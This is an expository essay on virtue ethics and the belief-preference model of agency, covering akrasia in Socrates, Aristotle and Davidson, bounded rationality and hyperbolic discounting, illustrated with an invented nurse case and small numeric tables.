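# Virtue ethics and bounded agents: akrasia, salience, emotion and social roles compared with beliefs and preferences

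## Two ways of describing an agent

Virtue ethics is the approach to moral philosophy that centers on character. Virtue ethicists begin from traits such as honesty, courage and kindness, while consequentialists begin from the results of what people do and deontologists from duties and rules. The approach goes back to Plato and Aristotle in the West and to Confucius and Mencius in China. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), it fell out of favor briefly in the nineteenth century and re-emerged in English-speaking philosophy in the late 1950s.

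Virtue ethicists put character first, so they need a fairly detailed picture of the person who has it. The people in their examples judge that they ought to do one thing and then do another. They notice a friend's embarrassment, or miss it. They act out of anger or grief, and they have obligations as parents or doctors that other people don't have. Decision theorists and many economists use a much sparser "belief-preference model", in which an agent has beliefs about the world, a ranking of the ways it could turn out, and a rule for choosing between acts. Much of the argument between the two camps is about what is lost when someone redescribes the fuller person in the sparser terms, and whether the loss matters.

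### Desire, belief and direction of fit

The model has two sources, and they fit together less neatly than its single name suggests. One is a theory of what explains an action. David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act and that a desire is always needed too. Donald Davidson gave this idea its modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He proposed that whenever someone does something for a reason, they have a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believe that what they are doing is an action of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason and argued that it is also the action's cause.

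Davidson's example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wanting the light on explains his flipping the switch, but it gives him no reason for alerting the prowler, although the two are the same event. So a reason explains an action only under some description of it. Davidson also held that reasons are causes, because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not do it for that reason. He thought only causation could account for the difference. Many of his contemporaries had denied that reasons could be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with doing most of the work of overturning that consensus.

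Michael Smith defended a stricter form of the claim in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). He argued that a reason that moves someone to act consists of a desire for some end and a belief that acting in this way would achieve it. His argument relies on a contrast that philosophers call direction of fit, which Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the man's list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record, and desires are like the list. Smith argued that having a reason that moves one to act means having a goal, and that only a state that works like the list could amount to having a goal.

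In 1994 he tried to replace the metaphor with a definition. When a person has a perception with the content that *p* is false, a belief that *p* tends to go out of existence, whereas a desire that *p* tends to last and disposes the person to make *p* true. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, described cases that don't fit this definition. Sue supports the 49ers but stops whenever they start to lose, so her desire disappears as a belief should. Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 survives any appearance that it is false. Someone could repair the definition by saying that the person comes to *believe* that *p* is false, but that would use the notion of belief to define belief.

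This is an objection to a definition, and beliefs and desires may differ even without one. But it weakens the Humean argument from direction of fit. Some virtue ethicists want to say that a kind person's perception of distress can move her to help without a separate desire, and the argument was meant to rule that out. Philip Pettit replied to Smith in the same journal within the year, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987). He thought that Smith had not brought out the central issue between the two sides.

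### Expected utility

The other source is a theory of choice under risk. Call a list of possible consequences, with a probability for each, a prospect. Write *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the consequences, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for their probabilities, and *u* for a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to consequences the agent prefers. The expected utility of a prospect *P* is then

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

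and the rule is to choose the prospect with the highest total.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 where such numbers could come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives one version of their conditions. The agent can compare any two prospects, and her preferences are never circular. If she ranks *P* above *Q* and *Q* above *R*, some gamble between *P* and *R* is exactly as good to her as *Q*. And if she likes *P* at least as much as *Q*, mixing each of them with the same chance of *R* doesn't change that order. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if she were maximizing V, whether or not she thinks about utilities or calculates anything.

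The gambles also fix the distances between the numbers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero point and the size of the unit remain arbitrary, and the method doesn't allow her utilities to be compared with somebody else's.

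In their 1944 theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known. The statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption in 1954. He derived both the agent's degrees of belief and her utilities from her preferences among acts, provided those preferences are orderly enough. Economists now use the 1944 theory for risk and Savage's subjective version for uncertainty. Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that they use both to explain, predict and prescribe.

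The formula can be used in three ways. As a description, it is a hypothesis about what people will do. As a standard of rationality, it tests whether someone's preferences are consistent, whatever they are for. As part of a moral theory, a use economists mostly leave to philosophers, it needs a particular ranking of outcomes, for instance by the well-being of everyone affected, and it then identifies the right act. An objection to one use may not apply to another. Experimental subjects typically weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, by a factor of about 1.97 on average in a meta-analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality reports. That counts against the formula as psychology, but a defender of the standard can reply that people are making a mistake. Utilitarians have a similar defence. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, traces the distinction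 between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure through John Stuart Mill and R. M. Hare. A utilitarian can hold that the best consequences make an act right and still advise people to follow simple rules when they are short of time or energy.

The two sources also differ in what the agent's attitudes are about. Davidson's pro attitudes are directed at kinds of action, and they include a sense of duty and respect for social conventions. Expected utility theorists rank consequences. If those consequences are complete ways the world could be, regardless of who brings them about or how, the agent has what we can call world-state preferences. These preferences exclude much of what Davidson counted as pro attitudes.

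### A nurse at the end of a shift

In an invented case, a tired nurse who is about to go home can either check on one more patient or leave. Checking would catch any problem in time, but it takes a little effort and delays her slightly, so it has a utility of −2. There is a 5% chance that the patient is deteriorating, in which case leaving has a utility of −100. If he is well, leaving has a utility of 0. The expected utility of leaving is therefore 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 0 = −5, which is worse than −2, so she should check.

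She leaves.

An observer who wants to keep the model can change the numbers.

| Assumption | Checking | Leaving | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking costs 2, risk is 5% | −2 | −5 | Check |
| Checking costs 6, risk is 5% | −6 | −5 | Leave |
| Checking costs 2, risk is 1% | −2 | −1 | Leave |

Either change fits what she did, as does any other pair of figures in which the cost of checking exceeds 100 times the probability. We cannot use her leaving to test the assumption that she was maximizing anything.

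Her colleagues might give quite different explanations. She may have thought she ought to check but gone home anyway, or walked past without noticing that the patient's breathing had changed. She may have been irritated because he had been rude to her all evening, or thought that he became the night staff's patient once their shift began.

Some of these explanations fit the table more easily than others. A nurse who missed a sign acts as if the risk were 1%, but so does a nurse who studied the chart and sensibly concluded that it was 1%, and only the first was careless. Irritation could be treated as a stronger preference against checking that lasts about as long as the mood. If the nurse believed that a colleague would look in, the chance of the patient going unseen really was lower. But she may have thought that checking was not her job whether or not anyone else did it, and a ranking of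 world-states has no obvious place for that unless the outcomes are rewritten to include whose job it was. The nurse who acted against her own judgement fits worst, because she thought the top row of the table was correct.

Whether the model can describe her at all depends on what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, preferences are just patterns of choice. She left, so she preferred leaving, and acting against one's preference is impossible by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. On that view, a person can at least fail to choose what she prefers, but her choices are no longer enough to establish what her preferences are.

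A defender of the model can fairly object that one choice is weak evidence for anything. An observer could gather more by showing the nurse a chart that puts the risk at 5%. If she had thought it was 1%, she will turn back. If her reluctance to check outweighs any risk up to 6%, she will keep walking. If she acted against her judgement, she may agree with every figure on the chart and still go home, perhaps feeling bad about it. The observer can therefore tell these explanations apart, but only after learning what she believed, what she noticed and how she felt afterwards. Virtue ethicists also think it reckless to credit someone with a virtue on the strength of a single act, especially without knowing her reasons.

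### Virtue and Aristotle's four characters

A virtue is a settled disposition to notice, feel, choose and act well in some area of life. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because cheats get caught does what an honest person would do, but he lacks the virtue. An honest person counts the fact that a statement would be a lie as a strong reason in itself not to make it. Her honesty also shows in the friends she chooses, what she finds funny and how she feels when a dishonest scheme succeeds.

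A virtuous person needs good dispositions and practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, which is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on virtue ethics explains it by comparing a virtuous adult with a nice adolescent. Both mean well, but the adolescent makes a mess of things more often because he does not know how to bring about the good he intends or is wrong about what would benefit the other person. He also tends to weigh the inconvenience of an honest act against its honesty, while a wise person may see that only the honesty matters in that situation. Practical wisdom comes mostly with experience, and nobody has described in detail what it consists of.

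Andrew Yuengert's *The Problem of Virtue in Economics* (2018) contrasts Aristotle's virtues with the belief-preference model. In mainstream economics, an agent already has her preferences when the choice problem begins, and she does not reflect on them or choose them. Aristotle's virtues are habits of choosing that shape what a person wants and which options she takes seriously. Adding a "preference for justice" to the utility function therefore misses what Aristotle meant by being just. Yuengert does not conclude that economists should rebuild their models, which he compares to an eye that is not at fault for being unable to hear.

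Aristotle sorted people by how their judgement and desires relate to each other, and four of the characters he described matter most here. Suppose checking is the right thing for the nurse to do.

- The temperate nurse checks, and has no contrary desire to overcome.
- The continent nurse badly wants to go home, and checks in spite of it.
- The akratic nurse judges that she should check, and intentionally leaves.
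- The vicious nurse thinks her own comfort matters more, and leaves without a struggle.

(Aristotle himself tied temperance and akrasia in the strict sense to bodily pleasures. Modern philosophers use the words more widely, as the example does.)

An observer who records only what the four nurses do will see two kinds, because the temperate and continent nurses both check and the akratic and vicious nurses both leave. The vicious nurse fits the belief-preference model very well because she acts on her ranking, though it is a bad one. The akratic nurse, by contrast, acts against her own judgement, which Aristotle explained as a failure to have or use some piece of knowledge at the moment of acting.

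Ranking the temperate nurse above the continent one may seem unfair, since the continent nurse had the harder evening. Philippa Foot's answer was that it depends on the source of the difficulty. A very poor woman who returns a full purse deserves particular admiration, because her circumstances make it hard. If it is hard only because she is tempted to keep other people's money, the difficulty is a flaw in her. In the nurse's case, exhaustion after a long shift looks like a circumstance, while callousness towards the patient looks like a flaw. Many real cases will involve both, and Foot's distinction gives no way to separate them.

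### Bounded agents

A bounded agent has limited knowledge, attention, time, computing power or control over her own conduct. The term "bounded" comes from Herbert Simon's work in economics in the 1950s, and virtue ethicists seldom use it. Calling Aristotle's akratic or continent person a bounded agent is an interpreter's choice. It helps the comparison, but it also suggests from the start that the person lacks something.

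Simon criticized the idea of an "economic man" who knows all his options, foresees their consequences and works out which is best. He pointed out that this is impossible even in chess, because solving the game exactly would require looking at more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Instead of maximizing, he proposed satisficing, which means accepting the first option that meets a threshold for being good enough. For example, a nurse who needs someone to cover for her can ring down the staff list and accept the first colleague who can arrive within ten minutes, without ranking everyone on it.

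Economists soon found a way to fit satisficing into the theory of maximization. If the time and effort spent thinking count against the payoff, stopping early may be the best policy, and the satisficer is then a maximizer under constraints. Savage was less sure that this could work. On his own theory, someone who has bet money on a remote digit of π ought to compute the digit, even if the computation would cost more than the prize. He suspected that any attempt to include the effort of thinking in the theory would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it. Simon wanted to know what procedure people actually follow, and a model in which they behave *as if* they had solved a harder problem does not describe that procedure.

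In his early work, Herbert Simon wrote that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". On that view, maximizing remains the ideal and everyone falls short of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some epistemologists instead question the standard. They argue that complete consistency is the wrong standard for human beings because no one could check all her beliefs for consistency.

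Simon describes limits of knowledge and computation, but agents are bounded in other ways too. A person can also lack self-control. The akratic nurse has already worked out correctly what she should do, so thinking faster would not help her. People also depend on one another. The nurse can do her job only if her colleagues tell her the truth and the night staff turn up.

Smith (2025) argues that self-control and dependence on others matter even for an ideal agent. As he reconstructs it, the Humean ideal is someone who has the greatest possible capacity to know the world and to realize her desires, whatever they are, and whose capacities do not depend on luck. But an agent exists over time. If she knows the world and gets what she wants today only because yesterday she happened not to want to deceive her future self, her success is fragile. It is also fragile if it depends on other people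 happening not to want to deceive her. Smith concludes that ideal agents need self-control, and that they must want agents to have the capacities to know the world and realize their desires, and must not want to interfere with the use of those capacities. This contradicts the Humean premise that an ideal agent could want anything at all. A Humean might reject the demand for robustness and say that an agent who succeeds by luck has still succeeded. But it is hard to see how more information or computing power would remove either vulnerability.

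This leaves open which features of the virtue ethicist's person are limitations and which are part of acting well. Yuengert gives reasons for seeing the virtues both as a response to limitations and as part of acting well. He argues that people need the virtues because the world is contingent: the situations they face are particular and obscure, and passion can distort their reasoning. People would have little need for the virtues in a fully specified decision problem. But he also holds that acting well is itself part of a good life. Most people think a lion in a zoo is missing something, even though it has food, mates and a devoted medical staff.

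We can apply the question to the nurse by imagining her without her limits. With perfect information and unlimited time to think, she would have no reason to satisfice and might as well find the best cover available. Nobody would regret it if akrasia disappeared too. Strength of will is a stranger case, since it is useful only to someone with a contrary desire to resist. Her worry about the patient and her sense that he is hers to look after are harder to classify. They might be rough substitutes for a calculation she could now do properly, or they might be part of being a good nurse however well she could calculate.

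## Akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement

Akrasia is intentionally doing one thing while judging that another available act would be better. Most people think they have done it, for example by having one more drink or staying on the sofa when they had work to do. Socrates held that nobody ever acts this way. If he was right, the belief-preference model leaves nothing out here, because the nurse who went home must have thought that going home was better.

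### Socrates' argument

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates asks the sophist Protagoras about the popular opinion that someone can know what is best, be able to do it, and still do something else because of pleasure, pain, love or fear. People who hold this opinion think of knowledge as a slave that any other force can drag about. Socrates and Protagoras both disagree, and Socrates argues against the opinion in the case of pleasure.

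1. People sometimes do what they know to be bad because pleasure overcomes them. This is the popular view that Socrates wants to refute.
2. Pleasures such as overeating are bad only because they lead to illness, poverty and other pains, or cost us greater pleasures. Painful things such as surgery and physical training are good only because they lead to pleasure or to relief from pain.
3. So "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing, and so are "bad" and "painful".
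4. We can therefore put "the good" in place of "pleasure" in the popular view. It now holds that people do what they know to be bad because the good overcomes them, which sounds ridiculous.
5. The good that wins must be too small to justify the bad that comes with it, or the person would have made no mistake. Being overcome therefore means accepting a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.
6. In terms of pleasure and pain, it means accepting more pain for less pleasure. Whether the pleasure comes now or later makes no difference to how much of it there is.
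7. But pleasures look larger when they are near, as objects do. An art of measurement would correct the error, so anyone who makes it lacks knowledge.

Plato's Socrates therefore concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance. He then concludes more generally that nobody willingly goes after what he *thinks* is bad, and uses this to argue that courage is a kind of wisdom about what is and isn't dreadful.

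The argument supports less than that. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, reads it as two reductions to absurdity, both aimed specifically at the idea of knowingly being overcome by pleasure. It would take a separate argument to rule out acting against one's judgement out of anger. The identification of good with pleasure is also open to doubt. Protagoras at first says that some pleasant things are not good. He and the other sophists later accept the equation, but the only support Socrates has given for it is that ordinary people could not name any other end.

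Even if we grant the hedonism, the argument has another gap. Socrates says that when the pleasures of a course of action outweigh its pains, you must take it. This is fine as advice to a hedonist, but as a claim about what people do, it assumes that they always follow their own measurements of pleasure and pain, which the popular view denies. The argument shows that the akratic person makes a bad choice, but she might know it is bad when she makes it.

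Socrates' explanation does fit some cases. The walk to the patient's bed may have seemed longer to the nurse because it was immediate, so she put the disutility of checking at 6 when it was really 2. If so, she misjudged the disutility, and an expected utility theorist can describe that mistake without adding anything to the model.

### Knowing as a drunk person knows

Aristotle takes up the problem in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He first argues that we can't solve it by saying that akratic people act only against opinion and never against knowledge, because some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know.

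He then points out that people can have knowledge without using it, and that acting against one's knowledge is extraordinary only if one is using it at the time. A man may know that dry food is good for all human beings, that he is human, and that food of a certain kind is dry, yet fail to know, or to bring to mind, that the food in front of him is of that kind.

So far this could be simple forgetfulness. Aristotle gets closer to akrasia by comparing the akratic person with someone asleep, mad or drunk, who has knowledge in one sense and lacks it in another. He says anger and sexual desire alter the body and put people in a similar condition. Their ability to say the right words proves nothing, since drunks can recite the verses of Empedocles and beginners can string together the phrases of a subject before they understand it.

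Aristotle's last explanation of akrasia uses what scholars call practical syllogisms, which connect a general belief and a belief about the particular case to an action. In *Akrasia and conflict in the Nicomachean Ethics*, Erginel (2016) calls the two syllogisms in this passage "good" and "bad".

| | General belief | Particular belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good syllogism | Sweet things are bad for health | This is sweet | I should not eat this |
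| Bad syllogism | Sweet things are pleasant | This is sweet | This is pleasant |

Aristotle mentions a general belief that forbids tasting but doesn't spell it out, and the version in the table is Erginel's suggestion. Both syllogisms use the same particular fact. When the person has an appetite for sweet things, it moves her towards the food, and she connects the fact with the belief about pleasure. So in a way she acts on a belief, and that belief doesn't contradict her others, since a cake can be both pleasant and unhealthy. The conflict is between her appetite and right reason. Aristotle adds that animals can't be akratic because they have no general beliefs to act against.

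Aristotle concludes that Socrates' position "actually seems to result". On his account, knowledge in the strict sense is never dragged about, because akrasia affects only perceptual knowledge of the particular case. Scholars dispute how much this concedes to Socrates, and much of the dispute is about whether the Greek phrase *teleutaia protasis* means "last premise" or "last proposition". The phrase refers to what the akratic person either lacks or has only in the way a drunk has the verses he recites.

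On the traditional, or intellectualist, reading, the akratic person lacks the last premise, "this is sweet". Without it she never reaches the conclusion, so she is unaware that she is doing wrong, and Socrates was largely right. Defenders also cite Aristotle's remark that anyone who puts such premises together must act at once unless something prevents it. They infer that the conclusion is the action, so a person who doesn't act hasn't drawn it. Erginel replies that this leaves no room for the struggle between appetite and reason that Aristotle describes. A person's own desires could also be what prevents her from acting, since in the sentence after his remark about acting at once, Aristotle uses the same verb for an obstacle inside the person.

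If the words mean "last proposition", the akratic person may have concluded "I should not eat this". Some scholars think she can even see this with complete clarity, which would mean Aristotle agrees with popular opinion. Erginel rejects that too, because Aristotle refers to the akratic's "ignorance" wearing off, and all 23 uses of the noun in the *Nicomachean Ethics* convey some kind of cognitive failure. Erginel concludes that some akratic people are aware they are acting wrongly, but none is clearheaded about it.

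This seems to fit Aristotle's partial agreement with Socrates best. On this reading, he accepts that clear knowledge always prevails but reverses Socrates' explanation. Socrates thinks people act badly because they miscalculate, so calculating better would help them. It would not help the person Aristotle describes, because desire interferes with what she already knows, and the knowledge returns afterwards as it does when a drunk sobers up.

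A story from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin is hard for both Socrates and Aristotle to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) quotes his description of a college dinner where the ice-cream dessert has one segment for each person, and he takes two. He doesn't snatch them or lose control of himself. People often give in to temptation, he wrote, "with calm and even with finesse". He has not obviously miscounted the segments, as Socrates' account would suggest, and he is nothing like the drunk to whom Aristotle compares the akratic person. Aristotle could insist that Austin was only mouthing his principles, but sincere and sober speech seems to be as good evidence of clearheaded akrasia as we could expect.

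### Davidson's three principles

Davidson, who gave the belief-desire theory of action its modern form, had no doubt that people act akratically. In a 1970 paper, "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?", he tried to explain why it nevertheless seems impossible. (Richard Holton later argued that "weakness of will" properly means abandoning a resolution, but in this debate it means akrasia.) Davidson found three claims plausible:

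- **P1.** If someone wants to do *a* more than *b* and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do *a* if she does either intentionally.
- **P2.** If someone judges that it would be better to do *a* than *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than *b*.
- **P3.** People sometimes act akratically.

The first two seem to rule out the third. Suppose the nurse judges it better to check than to leave. By P2, she wants to check more than to leave, so by P1 she will check if she intentionally does either. She therefore cannot intentionally leave while judging it better to check.

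Davidson's solution depends on exactly what the akratic person judges. The nurse first judges that checking is better in light of the risk to the patient, and that leaving is better in light of how tired she is. These judgements are conditional, and they don't contradict each other because each compares the acts in relation to only one consideration. She then judges that checking is better in light of all the considerations together. Davidson argues that this "all things considered" judgement is still conditional. It relates checking to a set of considerations without settling that checking *is* better, which would be an unconditional or "all-out" judgement. The encyclopedia entry compares her to Hercule Poirot, who can see that all his evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it.

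P2 applies only to all-out judgements. On Davidson's view, as Tenenbaum explains it, the akratic nurse judges that checking is better all things considered, but she also judges all-out that leaving is better. She therefore wants to leave more than she wants to check, so she leaves, and all three principles remain true. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that a person who judges, on all the considerations, that she shouldn't eat some cake may still base her all-out judgement on only some of them, such as how delicious it is.

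Davidson thinks she is irrational, though she hasn't contradicted herself. She violates what he calls the principle of continence, under which people should do what they judge best given all the available relevant reasons. Being tired gives her a reason to leave, but in her own view she has no adequate reason to leave *rather than check*, so she can't make sense of what she does.

Michael Bratman tested this account with the example of Sam, who is depressed and has drunk much of a bottle of wine, although he needs to be up early with a clear head. A friend lists the reasons against drinking and asks how Sam could think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

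If Sam means what he says, he has made the all-out judgement and failed to act on it, which Davidson has to call impossible. Davidson can say that Sam thinks abstaining is best only in light of his reasons, but nothing in the story suggests that Sam is still undecided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weakness of will, most later philosophers have concluded that Davidson showed how only one unusual form of akrasia is possible.

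If Sam's case is possible, either P1 or P2 must be false, and P2 looks less plausible. Michael Stocker argued that mood, energy and interest affect whether people are moved by what they value. Alfred Mele argued that how strongly a person wants something can differ from how good she judges it to be, for instance because a reward is close at hand.

But dropping P2 altogether would be a mistake. R. M. Hare, who thought akrasia impossible, warned that without it, ignoring one's judgement of what is best would be no odder than passing over the roundest stone nearby and picking up another. Bratman similarly argued that working out what is best would then matter to action only if one happened to care about it, as with working out what is chic. We could instead read P2 as a claim about agents who are working properly. On this reading, people who judge one act better usually want to do it more, and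 something has gone wrong when they don't.

### What a model has to add

On the revealed-preference view, Sam prefers whatever he chooses, so he prefers drinking and can't be akratic. An economist who followed the nurse for a year might find that some nights she checks and other nights she leaves. He could describe her preferences as inconsistent or as changing over time, but he could never find her acting against a preference she had at the time.

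Hare came to a similar conclusion about moral judgement. He thought that the judgement "I ought to check" entails a command to oneself, "Let me check", and that nobody sincerely accepts such a command without obeying it if she can. What a person does therefore settles what she really judged best. Hare explained apparent akrasia in two ways. Some people are psychologically unable to do otherwise, as he thought Medea was. Others use "ought" in inverted commas, and mean only that most people would say they ought to do it. Both things happen, but Austin's taking two helpings doesn't seem to fit either description.

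A model that allows for akrasia needs at least one more part. The simplest addition is a judgement that is separate from motivation. As an illustration, let J(*x*) be how good the agent judges an act to be, and let D(*x*) be a desire or aversion that her judgement doesn't control. Her motivation to do *x* could then be

M(x) = wJ(x) + D(x)

where *w* is how strongly her judgement moves her, and she does whatever has the highest M. Suppose that *w* is 1 and that the nurse judges checking to be worth −2 and leaving −5. She has no separate feeling about leaving, and only her aversion to checking varies.

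| Aversion to checking | Motivation to check | Motivation to leave | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −5 | Checks easily |
| −2 | −4 | −5 | Checks in spite of her reluctance |
| −4 | −6 | −5 | Leaves against her judgement |

These are roughly the temperate, continent and akratic nurses, and all three make the same judgement. If D is always zero, akrasia can't occur. If *w* is zero, what she thinks best has no effect on what she does, which was Hare's worry about the stones.

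One ranking can't both record what she judges best and explain what she does when she acts against that judgement. A defender of the belief-preference model could reply that her utility function is M, which predicts what she does. But then nothing in the utility function represents her thinking that she should check. If her utility function is J instead, it represents that thought, but the rule that she chooses the highest-ranked act is false.

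A model of akrasia can also give the agent several systems that compete for control. In a passage Erginel cites, Aristotle says that something in the souls of akratic and continent people fights against reason. More recently, philosophers have related akrasia to dual-process theories in psychology, in which fast, automatic processes operate alongside slower, deliberate ones. Tamar Schapiro describes an instinctive "inner animal" that exerts pressure before the person has decided anything. On her account, the weak-willed person gives up her role as deliberator rather than deliberating badly, and arguably doesn't act at all.

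Explaining akrasia by competing systems within a person accounts easily for inner conflict, but it makes it harder to see why going home was something the nurse *did*. If one part of her simply overpowered another, going home seems more like something that happened to her, as if someone had carried her.

### Weakness and compulsion

Gary Watson pressed this worry in 1977. He agreed that people can knowingly act against their better judgement, but he doubted that people who do so are free to act otherwise. The article *Weakness of the Will* reconstructs his argument about a woman who judges that she should not drink and drinks anyway. Watson argues that she was unable to resist, because the other explanations fail. She can't have chosen not to resist, since in his view that would mean changing her judgement, and then she would no longer be acting against it. Saying that she made too little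 effort doesn't explain it either. If she thought resisting was worth the effort and was able to make it, we still need to know why she didn't.

Someone who accepts Bratman's story about Sam has a good reply to Watson's assumption that a person can't choose against her judgement without revising it. Sam seems to choose to drink while still thinking it best to abstain. If he can do that, he can presumably also think it best to resist and still choose not to. Watson would need an independent reason for saying that judgement controls the choice to resist but not the choice to drink.

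We can also consider what the weak person would have done in slightly different circumstances. If the ward manager had been standing in the corridor, the nurse would have checked, so she was evidently capable of checking. An irresistible impulse would have sent her home anyway. Watson could answer that the manager's presence would have given her an extra motive, and that responding to it doesn't show she could have checked with only the motives she had. That is fair, but it sets a very high standard for ability. We wouldn't normally say that a colleague who always arrives on time when the manager is there is unable to do so when the manager is away.

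Watson distinguished weakness from compulsion by a standard of normal self-control. The weak person gives in to desires that she could have resisted if she had developed the ordinary capacities for self-control, whereas even someone with those capacities could not resist a compulsive desire. *Resisting 'Weakness of the Will'* discusses this proposal as one response to an obvious objection to theories that explain weakness by the force of desire. The objection is that if the weak person's desires cause her to act as she does, she seems to be in the same position as the compulsive person.

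Watson's proposal makes the line between weakness and compulsion depend on what we can reasonably expect of human beings. A nurse who skips the check after eight hours at work may be weak, while one who collapses into a chair after thirty may not be. The proposal is partly right, but it shows only that the first nurse ought to have become someone who could do the check in those conditions, not that she could have done it that night.

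Watson had noticed a different contrast in an earlier paper, and August Gorman has since developed it. People normally act on a desire in order to satisfy it, but someone who acts compulsively may only want to be rid of it. Austin wanted his second helping, whereas a person with Tourette syndrome may carry out a tic just to make the urge stop. Addiction falls somewhere between these cases. Edmund Henden points out that some addicts go on taking a drug that no longer gives them pleasure, and that many try to stop with an effort that would be enough for most other tasks.

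### Huckleberry Finn

All the cases so far involve people whose judgement was right. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he fails to do it. Jonathan Bennett brought the episode into moral philosophy in 1974. On the modern definition Huck is akratic, because he acts against his better judgement, but hardly anyone wishes he had shown more self-control.

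Some philosophers have used cases like Huck's to question whether akrasia is always irrational. Alison McIntyre argues that a person's judgement about what is best can be wrong or badly supported, like any other judgement. Huck's judgement rested mainly on the property rights of Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and left out his friendship with Jim and much else that mattered. He may have had most reason to do what he did.

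Nomy Arpaly gives a less dramatic example. Emily has always thought she should get a doctorate in chemistry. During the program she becomes restless and sad, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to continue. Her talents don't suit the subject, and she is very unlike the students who are thriving. One day she quits on impulse, against her judgement. Arpaly thinks Emily acts rationally without knowing it. "An agent's best judgment is just another belief," she writes, and quitting conflicts with only that belief while fitting most of Emily's other beliefs and desires.

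Defenders of the traditional view reply that this confuses a good result with good reasoning. Emily judged that the balance of reasons favored staying and then ignored that judgement, so her reasoning was faulty even if the outcome was excellent. They are right that something is wrong with Emily, and with Huck, but the serious fault lies in what each of them concluded. If Huck had acted on his judgement, he would have been more consistent but would have responded worse to the reasons he had.

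McIntyre points out that the traditional view also has an awkward consequence. If acting against one's judgement is the grave fault, a person about to give in can avoid it by changing her mind. A nurse who tells herself on the way out that the patient is probably fine is no longer akratic. But McIntyre thinks she is usually less rational than the nurse who goes home admitting she should have checked.

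Whether Huck deserves moral credit is a separate question from whether he is rational. Arpaly and others argue that he does deserve credit, because he acts out of concern for his friend, whose well-being really is morally important. Clancy (2017), in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?*, notes that under the same theory war criminals can be blameworthy even if they sincerely believe that they are doing right. The theory does not give credit for every lucky failure of will. If Huck had meant to report Jim but was too lazy to make the trip, he would have deserved no credit, even though Jim would have been just as free. Clancy also argues that such theories are difficult to apply when one action expresses good attitudes towards some of its features and bad attitudes towards others.

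Aristotle could still count akrasia as a defect because, as Erginel explains, in his strict sense it means acting against a *true* principle. By that definition, a man who wrongly believes that fish is bad for him but can't resist grilled salmon isn't akratic, and neither is Huck. But a person who acts against her judgement can't tell from her own point of view whether it is true, so Davidson's principle of continence is still sensible advice for most people most of the time, including the nurse. It would have been bad advice for Huck, who had no way of knowing that he was an exception and would have turned Jim in if he had been incapable of acting against his judgement.

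## Self-control, resolutions and temperance

Many people who give in to temptation do what they think best at the time, unlike the akratic nurse, who thinks she should check on the patient even as she leaves. For example, a student decides on Monday to spend Friday evening revising, would rather go out when Friday comes, and on Saturday wishes she had stayed in. The belief-preference model can describe her without adding a separate judgement about what is best, provided that her preferences can change as Friday gets closer.

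### Preferences that reverse

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, compares different ways in which a reward could lose value the longer one has to wait for it. On the hyperbolic account that he defends, the present value of a reward is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay, and k is how steeply the person discounts delay. Suppose that k is 1 per day and that someone can have either 50 units of reward on day 10 or 100 units on day 13.

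| Today | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 13 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 | Later reward |
| Day 8 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 | Neither |
| Day 9 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/5 = 20 | Earlier reward |
| Day 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 | Earlier reward |

Between day 0 and day 10, the only change is that both rewards get closer. The later reward always takes three days longer, but on day 0 those three days raise the number we divide by from 11 to 14, or about a quarter, while on day 10 they raise it from 1 to 4. Since the later reward is only twice as large, it is worth more than the earlier one on day 0 but less on day 10.

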